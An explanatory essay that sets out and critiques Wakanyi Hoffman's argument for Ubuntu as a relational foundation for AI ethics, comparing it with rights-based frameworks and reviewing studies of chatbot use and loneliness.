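# Wakanyi Hoffman's argument for Ubuntu as a relational foundation for AI ethics

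## Who is Wakanyi Hoffman, and what does Ubuntu mean?

Wakanyi Hoffman is a Kenyan-born storyteller and researcher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She argues that AI ethics should start from Ubuntu, an African tradition which holds that people become persons through their relations with others. A developer taking this approach would first ask how an AI system will affect relationships, such as those between neighbours who share a problem or between people and their land.

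Much of AI ethics starts instead from a rights-based framework, which protects individuals through claims, such as privacy or non-discrimination, that others must respect. Hoffman does not reject rights, and speaks of a "right to relate", but she thinks a list of individual claims leaves out something important.

### From Kenyan newspapers to an AI lab

Hoffman went into journalism straight after college. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Building inclusive AI*, a podcast interview from late 2025, she recalls working for two of Kenya's top newspapers and trying to get stories about marginalised communities into print, but the coverage stayed on politics. She came to see this as an editorial choice influenced by the papers' financial backers. *Guest spotlight*, the Academy's accompanying written interview, mentions that she also worked briefly at a controversial magazine that criticised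 the government.

She pursued the same question at University College London, where she did a master's in development education and global learning. Although the course was about "global" education, she heard nothing in it about Indigenous knowledge, which a community develops and hands down itself, often orally and in one place. Her thesis proposed building that knowledge into education systems worldwide, according to *Wakanyi Hoffman*, a profile by The New Institute, the Hamburg research institute where she later held a fellowship.

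Hoffman next started the African Folktales Project. She told CanvasRebel, an online magazine, that when her first child was born she found hardly any children's books by African authors for children of African descent. She told DailyGood that most of the books at her children's international schools were English or American tales. So she started collecting the stories that elders had told her as a child and putting them online for anyone to use. The collection grew into a podcast and then a curriculum for teachers. The podcast host Samuele Tini, in *What if the ethical framework AI needs was coined thousands of years*, puts its reach at more than 21,000 teachers. That figure comes from a promotional blurb that does not explain how the teachers were counted.

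Hoffman's work involved Ubuntu before it involved AI. In June 2021, ServiceSpace's *Awakin Call* (2021), a profile from a volunteer-run organisation, introduced her as an "Ubuntu keeper" and did not mention AI. It described a student assignment at the Dadaab refugee camp in northern Kenya, where she learned that compassion runs both ways, so that whoever gives also receives.

### The 2021 paper on Indigenous data

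Five months after that profile, in *Indigenous data in effective humanitarian responses*, Hoffman (2021) applied her newsroom question to aid agencies. She argues that when a crisis hits, international agencies tend to presume that local authorities cannot cope. They check this presumption against existing data on local capacity, but those data come mainly from international agencies. What local people can already do is never recorded, so the data cannot correct the presumption.

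Her remedy is to treat local knowledge as data. She argues that folktales and songs store practical knowledge, such as how to find food in a drought or how an old dispute between two groups began. Elders memorise them and pass them on when the time is right. Hoffman points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when foreign staff could not travel and communities in remote areas organised their own response. She also acknowledges the obstacles. Managers in the Global North make the final decision even when field staff cooperate well, and some local workers tell donors only what they think donors want to hear.

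The paper covers Ubuntu in about half a page near the end and does not discuss AI. Hoffman translates Ubuntu "loosely" as a communal or collective effort, and recommends it as a way for foreign and local responders to share leadership and treat knowledge as belonging to everyone. This is more a suggestion than a finding, because the paper relies on other people's studies of local knowledge and its passage on Ubuntu gives no example of an agency that had tried the method. It is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

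Hoffman drew the connection to AI later, in the Academy's podcast. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns to produce language from very large amounts of published and digitised text. Many African scholars cannot get their work into the journals and media that circulate worldwide, and much Indigenous knowledge has never been written down. A model therefore learns a narrow view of the world, which people then mistake for a global one. Hoffman had made the same complaint about the aid agencies' records and, before that, about the newspapers.

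### Hamburg and Utrecht

Hoffman says she got interested in AI "by accident". At The New Institute, she joined a programme called Conceptions of Human Flourishing, which looked at what people need for a good life apart from material goods. She contributed African ethics, particularly Ubuntu. AI was becoming a mainstream subject at the time, so she began to speak about Ubuntu for AI and then received an invitation from Utrecht.

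Hoffman's job title varies between biographies, mostly because they come from different years. *Wakanyi Hoffman* (2024), from the Berlin arts centre HKW, lists her as an academic fellow in Hamburg in May 2024. What is a Good Life?'s *Engaging The Heart's Wisdom with Wakanyi Hoffman* (2024) still lists her as a fellow that August, and also as Indigenous knowledge curator for ServiceSpace's AI project. For 2025, University of Colorado Boulder's *Wakanyi Hoffman* lists her at Utrecht's Inclusive AI Lab as both lead researcher for sustainable African AI systems and a PhD researcher. A little later, the Academy's podcast calls her head of research. Inner Green Deal's *Ubuntu ethics and AI* lists her as the lab's co-director, as does Tini, under the surname Macharia-Hoffman. Neither page has a date, but co-director looks like the newest title.

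The setting suits Hoffman's work. Utrecht University's *Inclusive AI* describes a group that works on AI for the Global South and objects that today's systems learn overwhelmingly from data about Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The group takes its approach from the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which came out of the movement for Indigenous control of data. Hoffman's 2021 paper had already cited Stephanie Carroll, one of that movement's leading scholars.

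### What Hoffman has published

Hoffman appears not to have published an academic paper on Ubuntu and AI. The New Institute lists two publications by her, the humanitarian paper and a children's book, *Sala, Mountain Warrior* (2023). In the CanvasRebel interview, she says she has established a framework of Indigenous ethics for AI, based on Ubuntu, which people can use to build more humane systems. No published text of that framework seems to exist, though her doctoral research may produce one.

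Hoffman's views on AI are recorded mainly in interviews, talks and short biographies, which limits how much can be read into a single phrase. In interviews she seldom stops to define a term, and the Academy's interviewer mostly agrees with her and so doesn't ask difficult follow-up questions. Readers who want a step-by-step argument have to assemble it from her remarks.

Others connected Ubuntu with AI before Hoffman, and some of that work is more systematic. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a paper Sabelo Mhlambi published in July 2020 argued that the harms of automated decision-making violate Ubuntu's relational idea of the person. Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), counts Ubuntu among the roots of relational ethics, which judges actions by their effects on relationships and treats the separate individual as secondary.

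Ubuntu changes the reasoning in a standard puzzle where you can save either your mother or a stranger, but not both. Most moral theories can find some reason to save your mother. In a talk summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz says the Ubuntu reason is your long-standing relationship with her. The relationship itself justifies saving her, without any appeal to the total happiness that results.

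### The word and the maxim

*Ubuntu* comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, a group that includes Zulu and Xhosa. The stem *-ntu* appears in *umuntu*, a person, and *abantu*, people. The prefix *ubu-* makes an abstract noun, like the English "-ness" or "-hood", so *ubuntu* means something like "humanness" or "personhood". Many computer users know the word only as the name of a Linux operating system released in 2004. Birhane considers this use of the name an appropriation of a centuries-old term.

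People usually explain Ubuntu with a Nguni maxim, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*. It literally means that a person (*umuntu*) is a person (*ngumuntu*) through people (*ngabantu*). Hoffman uses the usual English version, "a person is a person through other persons". The Tutu Foundation UK's *The Spirit of Ubuntu* (2025) gives a looser one, "I am because you are". Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) observes that writers on AI ethics cite the maxim for several ideas at once, including mutual dependence, communal responsibility and the priority of care.

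The maxim makes sense if "person" has two meanings. The first *umuntu* is a member of the human species. The second is a person in a moral sense, someone who lives as a human being ought to live. It then means that a human being becomes a person, in this fuller sense, through dealings with other people. With only one meaning, the maxim would be either empty, because a person is obviously a person, or false, because nobody stops being human when alone on an island. The English word "humane" and the Yiddish loan "mensch" have a trace of the same double meaning.

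Hoffman calls Ubuntu "pan African", and in the podcast a quintessentially African way of thinking. This overstates how widespread the word is. Related words exist well beyond the Nguni languages, including *botho* in Tswana, *unhu* in Shona and *utu* in Swahili, which Hoffman would have heard growing up in Kenya. But these are all Bantu languages, the family to which Hoffman's own 2021 paper traces Ubuntu. People in large parts of West Africa, the Horn and the north speak non-Bantu languages, as do the Samburu of northern Kenya, among whom Hoffman has done research. Ubuntu could still be pan-African as an idea that many peoples hold under different names, but showing that takes evidence about what each of them believes.

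### Personhood as something earned

Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher who taught in the United States, gave the best-known philosophical account of this idea of a person. In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), he contrasts two ways of deciding who is a person. Western philosophers tend to look for a feature inside the individual, such as reason, will or memory, and count anyone who has it as fully a person from the start. In the African thought that Menkiti describes, the community comes first, and a human being becomes a person by taking on obligations to others and meeting them, which takes most of a lifetime and can end in failure.

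Menkiti draws part of his evidence from ritual. He reports that a small child's death calls for little formal mourning, while an old person's burial is elaborate because the old person had become much more of a person. In his account, the recently dead remain persons until no one living remembers them by name.

In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's written interview, Hoffman presents Ubuntu as an African idea of personhood and calls it "a measure of your good standing in community". She gives no philosophical source, but the remark fits Menkiti's account well and is rather cryptic without it. On that account, a rich man who never visits the sick and stays away from his neighbours' funerals is as human as anyone else in the village, but his poor standing with the others means he has not got far towards being a person. Hoffman's definition of Ubuntu now covers what a person is, whereas in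 2021 she described it as a method for working together.

Menkiti was describing African thought in general, with much of his material from West Africa, so applying his account to Ubuntu is an interpretation. Other African philosophers think he went too far. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that a human being is a person at any age and in any social position. He argued that people acquire status and character over the years, and that Menkiti had mistaken these for personhood. The dispute matters because if personhood brings moral protection, and people earn personhood by degrees, then infants and outcasts would seem to have less protection than respected elders. A defender of Menkiti can reply that he was describing moral achievement, and that basic protection rests on something else, such as being human. Hoffman has not said which of these views she accepts.

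### Ubuntu in South African public life

Ubuntu became known around the world through the end of apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule. The interim constitution of 1993 closed with a passage on how the country should deal with its past, which declared "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". In 1995 the new Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty, and several judges, including Yvonne Mokgoro, appealed to ubuntu in their reasoning.

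The Anglican archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which started its hearings in 1996. Victims testified in public about what the police, the army and the liberation movements had done to them. Perpetrators could apply for amnesty if their crime had a political purpose and they told the whole truth about it. Ubuntu was central to Tutu's defence of this bargain in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999). If people are persons through one another, a torturer damages his own humanity along with his victim's, and punishing him does not by itself repair either. The relationship needs repair, and that requires the truth to come out.

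Amnesty ended civil claims as well as criminal charges, so some relatives of murdered activists, including Steve Biko's family, went to court to defend their right to have a judge hear their case. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1996, holding that the interim constitution had authorised the amnesty in its closing passage, which also mentions ubuntu.

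## How does the argument run, and how does it differ from an ethics of individual rights?

Hoffman has not set her argument out as premises and a conclusion, but her two interviews with the Humanitarian Leadership Academy contain most of what it needs. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. "A person is a person through other persons." Hoffman quotes the maxim in these words.
2. People ought to protect the relationships through which they become persons. Hoffman never states this, but the argument fails without it.
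3. Ethics is about "safeguarding right relationships". These are Hoffman's words.
4. AI changes relationships among people, and between people and the land and planet. Hoffman gives examples, and the general statement is a reconstruction.
5. So anyone judging an AI system should look first at its effects on those relationships. This is also a reconstruction. Hoffman's nearest remark is that the right to relate should be "fundamentally influencing the way that we shape AI".

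Hoffman also makes a narrower argument in the written interview, where she says that a sustainable African AI system would take account of how communities are made up "because African cultures are predominantly communal". That reason rests on local custom, so it gives no guidance to developers where people live differently. The five steps start from a claim about all human beings, so if they hold, they apply to a chatbot in Utrecht as much as to one in Nairobi. Only a universal argument like this could make Ubuntu a foundation for AI ethics in general.

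### From how people develop to how they should live

Few people would dispute the maxim as a claim about development, since children learn to speak, to trust and to tell right from wrong through other people. But it doesn't follow that anyone ought to protect the relationships that shaped them. David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what "is" to what "ought" to be without explaining the step. The step needs explaining here because cruel relationships shape people too. A boy who grows up in a militia becomes who he is partly through his commander, and he has no duty to preserve that bond.

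One way to repair the argument is to use Menkiti's moral sense of "person", in which a human being becomes a person by living well with others. Hoffman's phrase "good standing in community" suggests this reading. The maxim is then already a claim about how to live, so the argument needs no further step to reach one. But a critic who thinks a hermit can live an excellent human life will reject the maxim itself, so the disagreement remains.

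A better repair starts from Hoffman's definition of ethics as safeguarding right relationships "so that the conditions for flourishing can be harmonious". If flourishing is good, and people cannot flourish without decent relationships, then they have a reason to protect those relationships. This argument works, but a defender of individual rights could accept it, because the flourishing might be only that of individuals. To offer a rival to an ethics of individual rights, Hoffman would have to show that a community or a landscape can flourish in its own right. She speaks of "planetary flourishing" in the podcast but does not argue for it.

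The word "right" raises a further difficulty. A landowner and his serfs may have a relationship that lasts for generations and keeps the peace. To call it wrong, Hoffman needs a standard for telling good relationships from bad ones. The obvious candidate is that each person has a dignity the others must respect, which is where many defenders of rights begin. Thaddeus Metz has proposed a standard drawn from African ethics instead, but Hoffman does not say whether she accepts it.

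The argument also needs a separate premise about land, because the maxim is about persons. Hoffman partly supplies one when she says that Indigenous people need to live on Indigenous land for their knowledge to grow. Land then matters because a community lives and learns there. This reason applies quite well to herders and their river, but much less well to a city dweller's relationship with the planet.

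### Does AI change relationships, and should they come first?

Hoffman's most concrete example comes from her research among the Samburu in northern Kenya. She told the Humanitarian Leadership Academy that the Ewaso Nyiro River should be about as big as the Hudson but has shrunk to a little stream because farms upstream siphon off the water. She expects data centres to eventually use such rivers for cooling. The damage she saw is evidence that outsiders can break a community's relationship with its land, but farming caused it, and her claim about AI is a prediction.

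The evidence about relationships among people is a little better. In Wits University's *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?* (2026), Rennie Naidoo asks what happens to care and obligation when machines mediate more of our relationships, and suggests that humanlike AI may change how South Africans understand attention and presence. Naidoo doesn't measure any of this. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

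It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from individualist ethics. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* (2024), Segun argues that the drive to maximise profit puts African values of relationship and dignity at risk. Hoffman makes a similar point about commercial technology entering humanitarian work. If the profit motive is the cause, taxes or competition law might be more useful remedies than a change of ethical theory.

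Hardly anyone would deny that AI changes relationships in some way, as telephones and roads did. The dispute is over what it means to put relationships "first". It could mean only that a developer should ask about relationships before turning to privacy, fairness and other concerns. It could also mean that relationships win whenever they conflict with an individual's claims. Suppose a woman secretly uses a chatbot to plan how to leave a violent husband. The chatbot is right to help her, even though it is helping to end a marriage. Hoffman can say, and surely would, that a violent marriage was never a right relationship. But the reason is what the husband does to the woman, so that judgement already includes her individual claim to safety. The case is no problem for the weaker reading of "first", but the stronger reading fails unless the idea of a right relationship includes protection of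 the individual from the beginning.

### The right to relate

Hoffman describes what AI ethics neglects as a right, "our right to relate with each other, and with the planet, and with place". In law, a right of this kind normally has a holder, someone else who owes a duty because of it, and an act that would breach it.

Every human being seems to hold the right to relate. Hoffman says that "we all" have this right, and that Ubuntu gives the individual the power to exercise it. This makes the right individual in form, though relational in content, which is surprising in a theory that puts relationships before individuals. Hoffman extends these relationships to "all forms of intelligences, including AI", but she insists that AI is not a person, so an AI system is presumably something people relate to, without having the right itself.

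It is less clear who holds the duty. Hoffman makes the individual user responsible for the ethics of engaging with AI. She adds that technology companies "absolutely must adhere to national, regional, and global ethics", and that policymakers and technology leaders need to be careful with other people's knowledge and languages. Near the end of the podcast, she says that the individual is accountable for how the community is shaped. All of them may well have responsibilities, but a Samburu herder who has lost a river needs to know whether to complain to the farm, the ministry that licensed it or a cloud company, and cannot work that out from a duty that everybody shares.

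Hoffman does not define a breach of the right to relate, though some of her examples would qualify. She objects to people who assume they can "just exploit and extract" from land, and to films in which artificial voices speak in an "African" accent that no African has. The clearest case is the river. Suppose a data centre takes so much of its water that herding becomes impossible, and the operator pays every family the full market value of its animals. That might settle an ordinary claim for damaged property. On Hoffman's view something is still wrong, because the families can no longer live with that land as they did, and the right to relate covers this loss even though money can't restore it.

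A right to relate makes more sense as a right against outsiders, who must not destroy the conditions in which people can relate properly to one another and to their surroundings. It cannot be a right to any relationship one wants, because a man could then claim a right to relate to a former partner who wants nothing to do with him. Treating it as a right against outsiders also makes the duty easier to assign, since it falls on whoever is about to destroy those conditions.

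When asked which priority people overlook most in AI ethics, Hoffman listed human rights alongside the right to relate and a right relationship with land. The Academy's glossary, whose wording is not hers, similarly describes the right to relate as challenging a focus on individual rights "alone". So Hoffman is extending existing rights. She has not said what should happen when the new right conflicts with an old one, for example when a community wants to record its elders' stories for a language model and one elder refuses.

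### Mhlambi and Gwagwa on the same ground

In the abstract of his 2020 paper, Sabelo Mhlambi says that the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view of personhood as rationality, a diagnosis missing from Hoffman's interviews. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Connor Wright (2020) explains that Mhlambi would instead treat personhood as a state that people maintain by serving their community, and that they can lose and regain. Mhlambi measures it against social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages these remains biologically human but is, in the Nguni phrase, "not a person".

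Predictive policing shows why this might matter. The software uses data on past behaviour to predict who will offend or where. Mhlambi objects that it treats people as separate from their community and reduces them to data points. Someone the software wrongly flags could complain under an ordinary rights-based framework. But suppose the police stop everyone on a few streets slightly more often, and each stop is lawful. No resident has much of a complaint, yet the whole neighbourhood may lose trust in the police. A relational approach can count that loss of trust directly as a harm.

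The attack on rationality is less convincing. "Rational" has at least two meanings. For Immanuel Kant, the capacity to reason about what one ought to do gives each person a dignity beyond price. In an AI textbook, a rational agent is a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. An engineer can build such an agent without holding any view about what makes someone a person. Mhlambi is right that a test of rationality threatens infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. But a test of service to the community also has trouble with infants and outcasts, as Menkiti's account does. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) mentions reason, but it attaches rights to being born human and requires no test. Mhlambi doesn't abandon human rights either, and presents Ubuntu in his title as a "human rights framework". In the Berkman Klein Center's *Sabelo Mhlambi on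 what AI can learn from Ubuntu ethics*, he accepts that building AI through fairness and consensus will be slow, and wants developers to focus on "the dignity of all people affected".

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, make a more cautious case. They start from a survey by other researchers, which found that AI guidelines around the world converge on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The guidelines differ on what these principles mean and how to apply them, and Western organisations wrote most of the guidelines. Gwagwa and his co-authors argue that Ubuntu should reinforce such principles rather than replace them. It would guide people in applying the principles in places with a history of exclusion.

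Their account of missing data describes three groups of people whom a focus on privacy can overlook. Some people appear in no database. Others appear only partly, often because they are poor. Still others are fully recorded but have too little money for governments or companies to care about them. Privacy law protects people from misuse of their data, but it does very little for a farmer whom every developer ignores.

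Gwagwa and colleagues note that autonomy, the principle that people should make their own decisions without undue pressure, may clash with communal decision-making. They borrow a solution from the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe, who holds that a community can help someone understand their circumstances and abilities, and the person then freely chooses how to pursue their own plan of life. This is useful because it keeps the individual's choice while changing how they arrive at it. Gwagwa and colleagues also call for a "collective rights approach" to AI, but never work one through for a particular system. They concede that communitarianism is not unique to Africa, and that Ubuntu resembles the golden rule found in many cultures. They argue for Ubuntu partly on openly symbolic grounds, saying that using an African value would help include Africans in a debate that has mostly left them out.

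### A promotion far from home

*Colonialismo* (De Mauro, 2026), a column in the Italian weekly *Internazionale*, reports an example from an essay in the online magazine *Aeon* by Fainos Mangena, a professor of philosophy and ethics at the University of Zimbabwe. Someone in Harare asks an AI system for advice about life. The answer depends partly on values that the system's Western makers built in, and those values may influence the person's behavior over the years, whether or not the person shares them. Suppose, for instance, that a woman asks a chatbot whether she should accept a promotion that would move her far from her community.

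On a rights-based approach, the developer must keep her conversation private, and her employer must not be able to read it. The chatbot must not give her worse advice because she is a woman or a Zimbabwean, and it must not manipulate her. She should be able to use it in her own language, which is hard to achieve because, by Mangena's count, only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages are supported. After that, the decision is hers. A chatbot could meet all of these requirements by asking what she wants from her career and comparing the two salaries.

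A developer following Hoffman would want the conversation to go differently. It might cover who depends on her, such as an ageing mother or a sister whose school fees she pays, and who else should have a say. It would also cover how she could meet her obligations from a distance. None of this means that she should stay. Many Zimbabweans support their relatives by working far away, and taking the higher salary might be the best thing she could do for everyone at home, so both approaches could lead to the same advice.

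The difference is clearer across many users. If a chatbot slightly pushes millions of people towards leaving, families and villages may change a great deal, even though each user chose freely and nobody's privacy was violated. A rights-based complaint needs somebody whose rights were violated, and here there may be no such person. This is probably the best case for Hoffman's approach. But the example is imaginary, and Mangena's premise about the chatbot's values would need testing on real answers, since a chatbot may mention the woman's mother even if Ubuntu played no part in its design.

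The relational version risks stereotyping people. A chatbot might assume that a woman in Harare must think communally, when she may want the promotion because her relatives take most of her wages. Ikuenobe's idea of autonomy is a reasonably good answer to this problem. The chatbot can help her think about her obligations, ask which of them she accepts, and leave the choice to her.

### Is the contrast overdrawn?

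Human rights have always been less individualistic than the contrast with Ubuntu suggests. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, says that everyone has duties to the community "in which alone the free and full development of his personality is possible". This is close to the Ubuntu idea that a person becomes a person through other persons.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African states adopted in 1981, goes much further. Alongside individual rights, it gives peoples a right to their natural resources, to development and to a satisfactory environment. It also gives individuals duties to their families and society, including a duty to support parents in need, which bears fairly directly on the woman in Harare. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has applied the peoples' rights in a case against Kenya, Hoffman's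 own country. In the 1970s, Kenya evicted the Endorois, a herding people, from their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. In a decision published in 2010, the Commission found that Kenya had violated the Charter and recommended that it return the land and pay compensation. Kenya has been slow to comply. But the case identified a holder of the right, a duty and a breach, and Hoffman's right to relate to land still needs all three.

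UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, uses similar language about AI. It starts from human rights and dignity, but it also lists flourishing ecosystems and "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" among its values, and explains that every human being belongs to a larger whole. Hoffman could agree with most of this, so relationships do not seem to be entirely missing from international AI ethics.

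Western philosophy has a relational tradition too. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the American psychologist Carol Gilligan describes two eleven-year-olds who consider whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Jake weighs life against property and says yes. Amy worries that the man might go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to look after her, so she wants the couple to find another way with the people around them. Gilligan argued that psychologists had wrongly marked down answers like Amy's. The ethics of care that grew out of such work judges actions by how well they meet the needs of people who depend on one another. Care ethicists criticised theories of justice and rights, so the contrast between relational and rights-based thinking is real, but it isn't a contrast between Africa and the West. Anye Nyamnjoh, writing for Afrika Techno Policy, notes that scholars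 often present Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, and asks what invoking it does.

Hoffman's complaint fits data protection law much better than it fits human rights as a whole. Under the European Union's data rules, consent and access belong mainly to the individual whom the data describe, even when the data also reveal something about relatives or neighbours. The London think tank Chatham House adds that African states may choose to comply with the EU's AI Act to reach European markets, and import individualist values along with it. A declaration that stresses interconnectedness is little help if companies follow rules made elsewhere.

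### The listener's question about redress

In the Academy's podcast, a listener, Rocío, asked how to ensure respect for human rights in a highly unregulated sector, and redress when AI causes harm. The host warned that the question was further from Hoffman's expertise. Hoffman answered by appealing to the right to relate. She said that large language models only mimic dialogue, that people should understand they are dealing with a machine, and that the real speakers of a language should shape the technology that uses it. She added that "each one of us has the ability to shape this technology".

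Some of these ways to prevent harm are sensible, but they don't help someone whom AI has already harmed. That person needs a claim, an opponent who must answer it, a body that can decide it, and a remedy such as money or a corrected record. Individual rights supply these things, at least in principle.

A Dutch scandal shows how much this matters. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used a risk model in which nationality counted as a warning sign. The repayments it demanded ruined many of them. The country's highest administrative court backed the authority's harsh approach until 2019, so for years the families' rights did not protect them. The data protection authority eventually fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, and the government promised wronged parents at least 30,000 euros each. Without individual claims, it would have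 been difficult even to identify whom the state had to pay.

Money could not repair all the harm, because some of the affected families had children in state care and many parents no longer trusted the government. Ubuntu could help here in a way Hoffman did not mention. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a proposal to build a process like South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission into the design of AI for use in Africa. Officials or engineers would have to tell the people they had harmed what they did, and the two sides would work out how to repair the relationship.

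In South Africa, amnesty took away victims' right to sue. A commission on AI harms could avoid this by letting people bring their own claims, whether or not they wanted to reconcile with the company that harmed them.

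## What would Hoffman's approach ask of AI systems and their builders?

Hoffman's approach sets some requirements for the chatbots people already use, and more for anyone building a new system. She told the Humanitarian Leadership Academy that AI is "hyper-individualised", by which she seems to mean that companies design it for one user at a time and give little thought to the people around that user. She added that a conversation with a large language model is really a monologue, in which "you're basically talking with yourself".

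### Is a chatbot conversation a monologue?

A conversation with a chatbot isn't literally a monologue. A chatbot can warn a user that two medicines are dangerous together, which she couldn't have learned by talking to herself if she didn't already know it. The episode note for IB Unplugged's *Indigenous Knowledge Systems in AI w/ Wakanyi Hoffman* (2025) even connects prompting, the writing of instructions to a model, with "co-creating knowledge". That sounds like the opposite of a monologue, though the phrase may be the hosts' and not Hoffman's.

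Her claim is stronger as a claim about who is present. She says that AI is not a person and has no body or experience of being human. A user therefore can't let a chatbot down, make amends to it, or look after it when it is ill. If people become persons through other persons, an evening with a chatbot doesn't help them become persons, however much they learn from it.

In her written interview with the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, however, Hoffman counts AI among the "intelligences" with which people can have a right relationship. This seems to contradict the monologue claim, since a monologue has nobody else to relate to. The two statements are consistent if a right relationship doesn't need a person on both sides. Hoffman already speaks of a right relationship with land, and a herder can treat a river well or badly without thinking of it as a person. A right relationship with AI would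 then mean using it for what it does well and remembering what it is.

The word "intelligences" is still a problem because it puts AI in the same class as people. Rebecca Ryakitimbo, a technologist who also works from Ubuntu, goes further in *Weaving the digital web*, inviting readers to treat AI as "a member of our community". Hoffman can't consistently agree, at least if membership works as Menkiti described, because a chatbot has neither obligations nor standing.

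### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Hoffman told CanvasRebel that her framework should help people interact with AI in ways that reduce disconnection and loneliness. A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gives only weak support to the worry that chatbots add to these problems. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, impersonal or open conversation. Loneliness fell slightly overall, and so did contact with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines. Heavier use was linked to greater loneliness, but participants were asked only to chat for at least five minutes a day and chose how much longer to continue, so this link is only a correlation.

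A newer experiment avoids the first problem by taking AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met people in person more often. The difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being.

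The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, but a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. The study is still the best evidence for Hoffman's worry, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for one day or fourteen.

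Only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. People mostly wanted practical help, and when they went without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. Chatbots may therefore isolate people by answering questions they used to ask one another, even if nobody mistakes a chatbot for a friend. That would support Hoffman's complaint about hyper-individualised design. But only about 8% of the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

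AI might also give people more time for each other. Hoffman has discussed on the Inner Green Deal podcast how AI could free up time in charities. But in this experiment, people who gave up AI did not work measurably longer hours, so there was little sign that AI had been saving them time to spend with friends.

The results are more mixed for chatbots that act as companions. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes a trial there in which 296 new students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those texting a student and about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's messages contained more empathy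 than the students', but students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need the chance to give something back. This explanation is close to what Hoffman's monologue claim implies, on its better reading.

Other trials have had more favourable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a companion bot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, gave 977 students a conversational AI programme, group therapy or a place on a waiting list. After twelve weeks, the AI group had improved most in anxiety and well-being, although these are different from loneliness. Relief after a session may not last. The University of British Columbia students also felt better after chatting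 with Sam, but they were hardly less lonely two weeks later.

One set of experiments comes close to testing the idea of "talking with yourself". Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks. Some used a chatbot designed to agree with them, and others used a neutral one that presented several points of view. The first group was less satisfied with their social lives afterward (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 55% of participants preferred the agreeable chatbot to a neutral one and a challenging one. How a company designs a chatbot can therefore affect how much using it resembles a monologue, and companies have a commercial reason to choose the worse design.

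This evidence suggests that developers should avoid flattery and, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, build assistants that encourage contact with other people, though it does not show that chatbots make people lonely in general. A chatbot might answer a question about a sick goat and then ask whether a neighbour has treated one. Users would probably find this annoying if it happened every time.

### A drought warning for Samburu herders

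Hoffman's demands on builders draw on her research among the Samburu, where she saw what farms had done to the Ewaso Nyiro River. She forecasts that data centres will use such rivers but names no planned site. The best-known large data centre project in Kenya, which Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in 2024, was for Olkaria, in a different river basin. The Ewaso Nyiro is still a good example of people upstream making a decision without involving the people who live with the result.

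Hoffman defines ethical AI as "building what is needed and necessary". Suppose an aid agency offers to build a drought-warning tool for a Samburu community that lives off cattle and goats. Under Hoffman's definition, the agency would first have to find out whether the herders need it, since Kenya's drought authority already publishes regular bulletins for Samburu County. If the herders say that they can already see a drought coming, but that fences keep them from the remaining grass, the agency should drop the software and help them negotiate with the landowners. If the bulletins arrive too late and in the wrong language, a weekly radio broadcast might be enough.

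Suppose, though, that the herders don't know which wells and pastures are still good, because scouts take days to walk back. A tool could collect spoken reports by phone and read out a summary in Samburu. The agency would have to involve the community in designing the tool, not just in testing the finished product. Engineers might define a drought by rainfall, while the women who fetch water might define it by how long they have to queue, and the women's definition could well be more useful.

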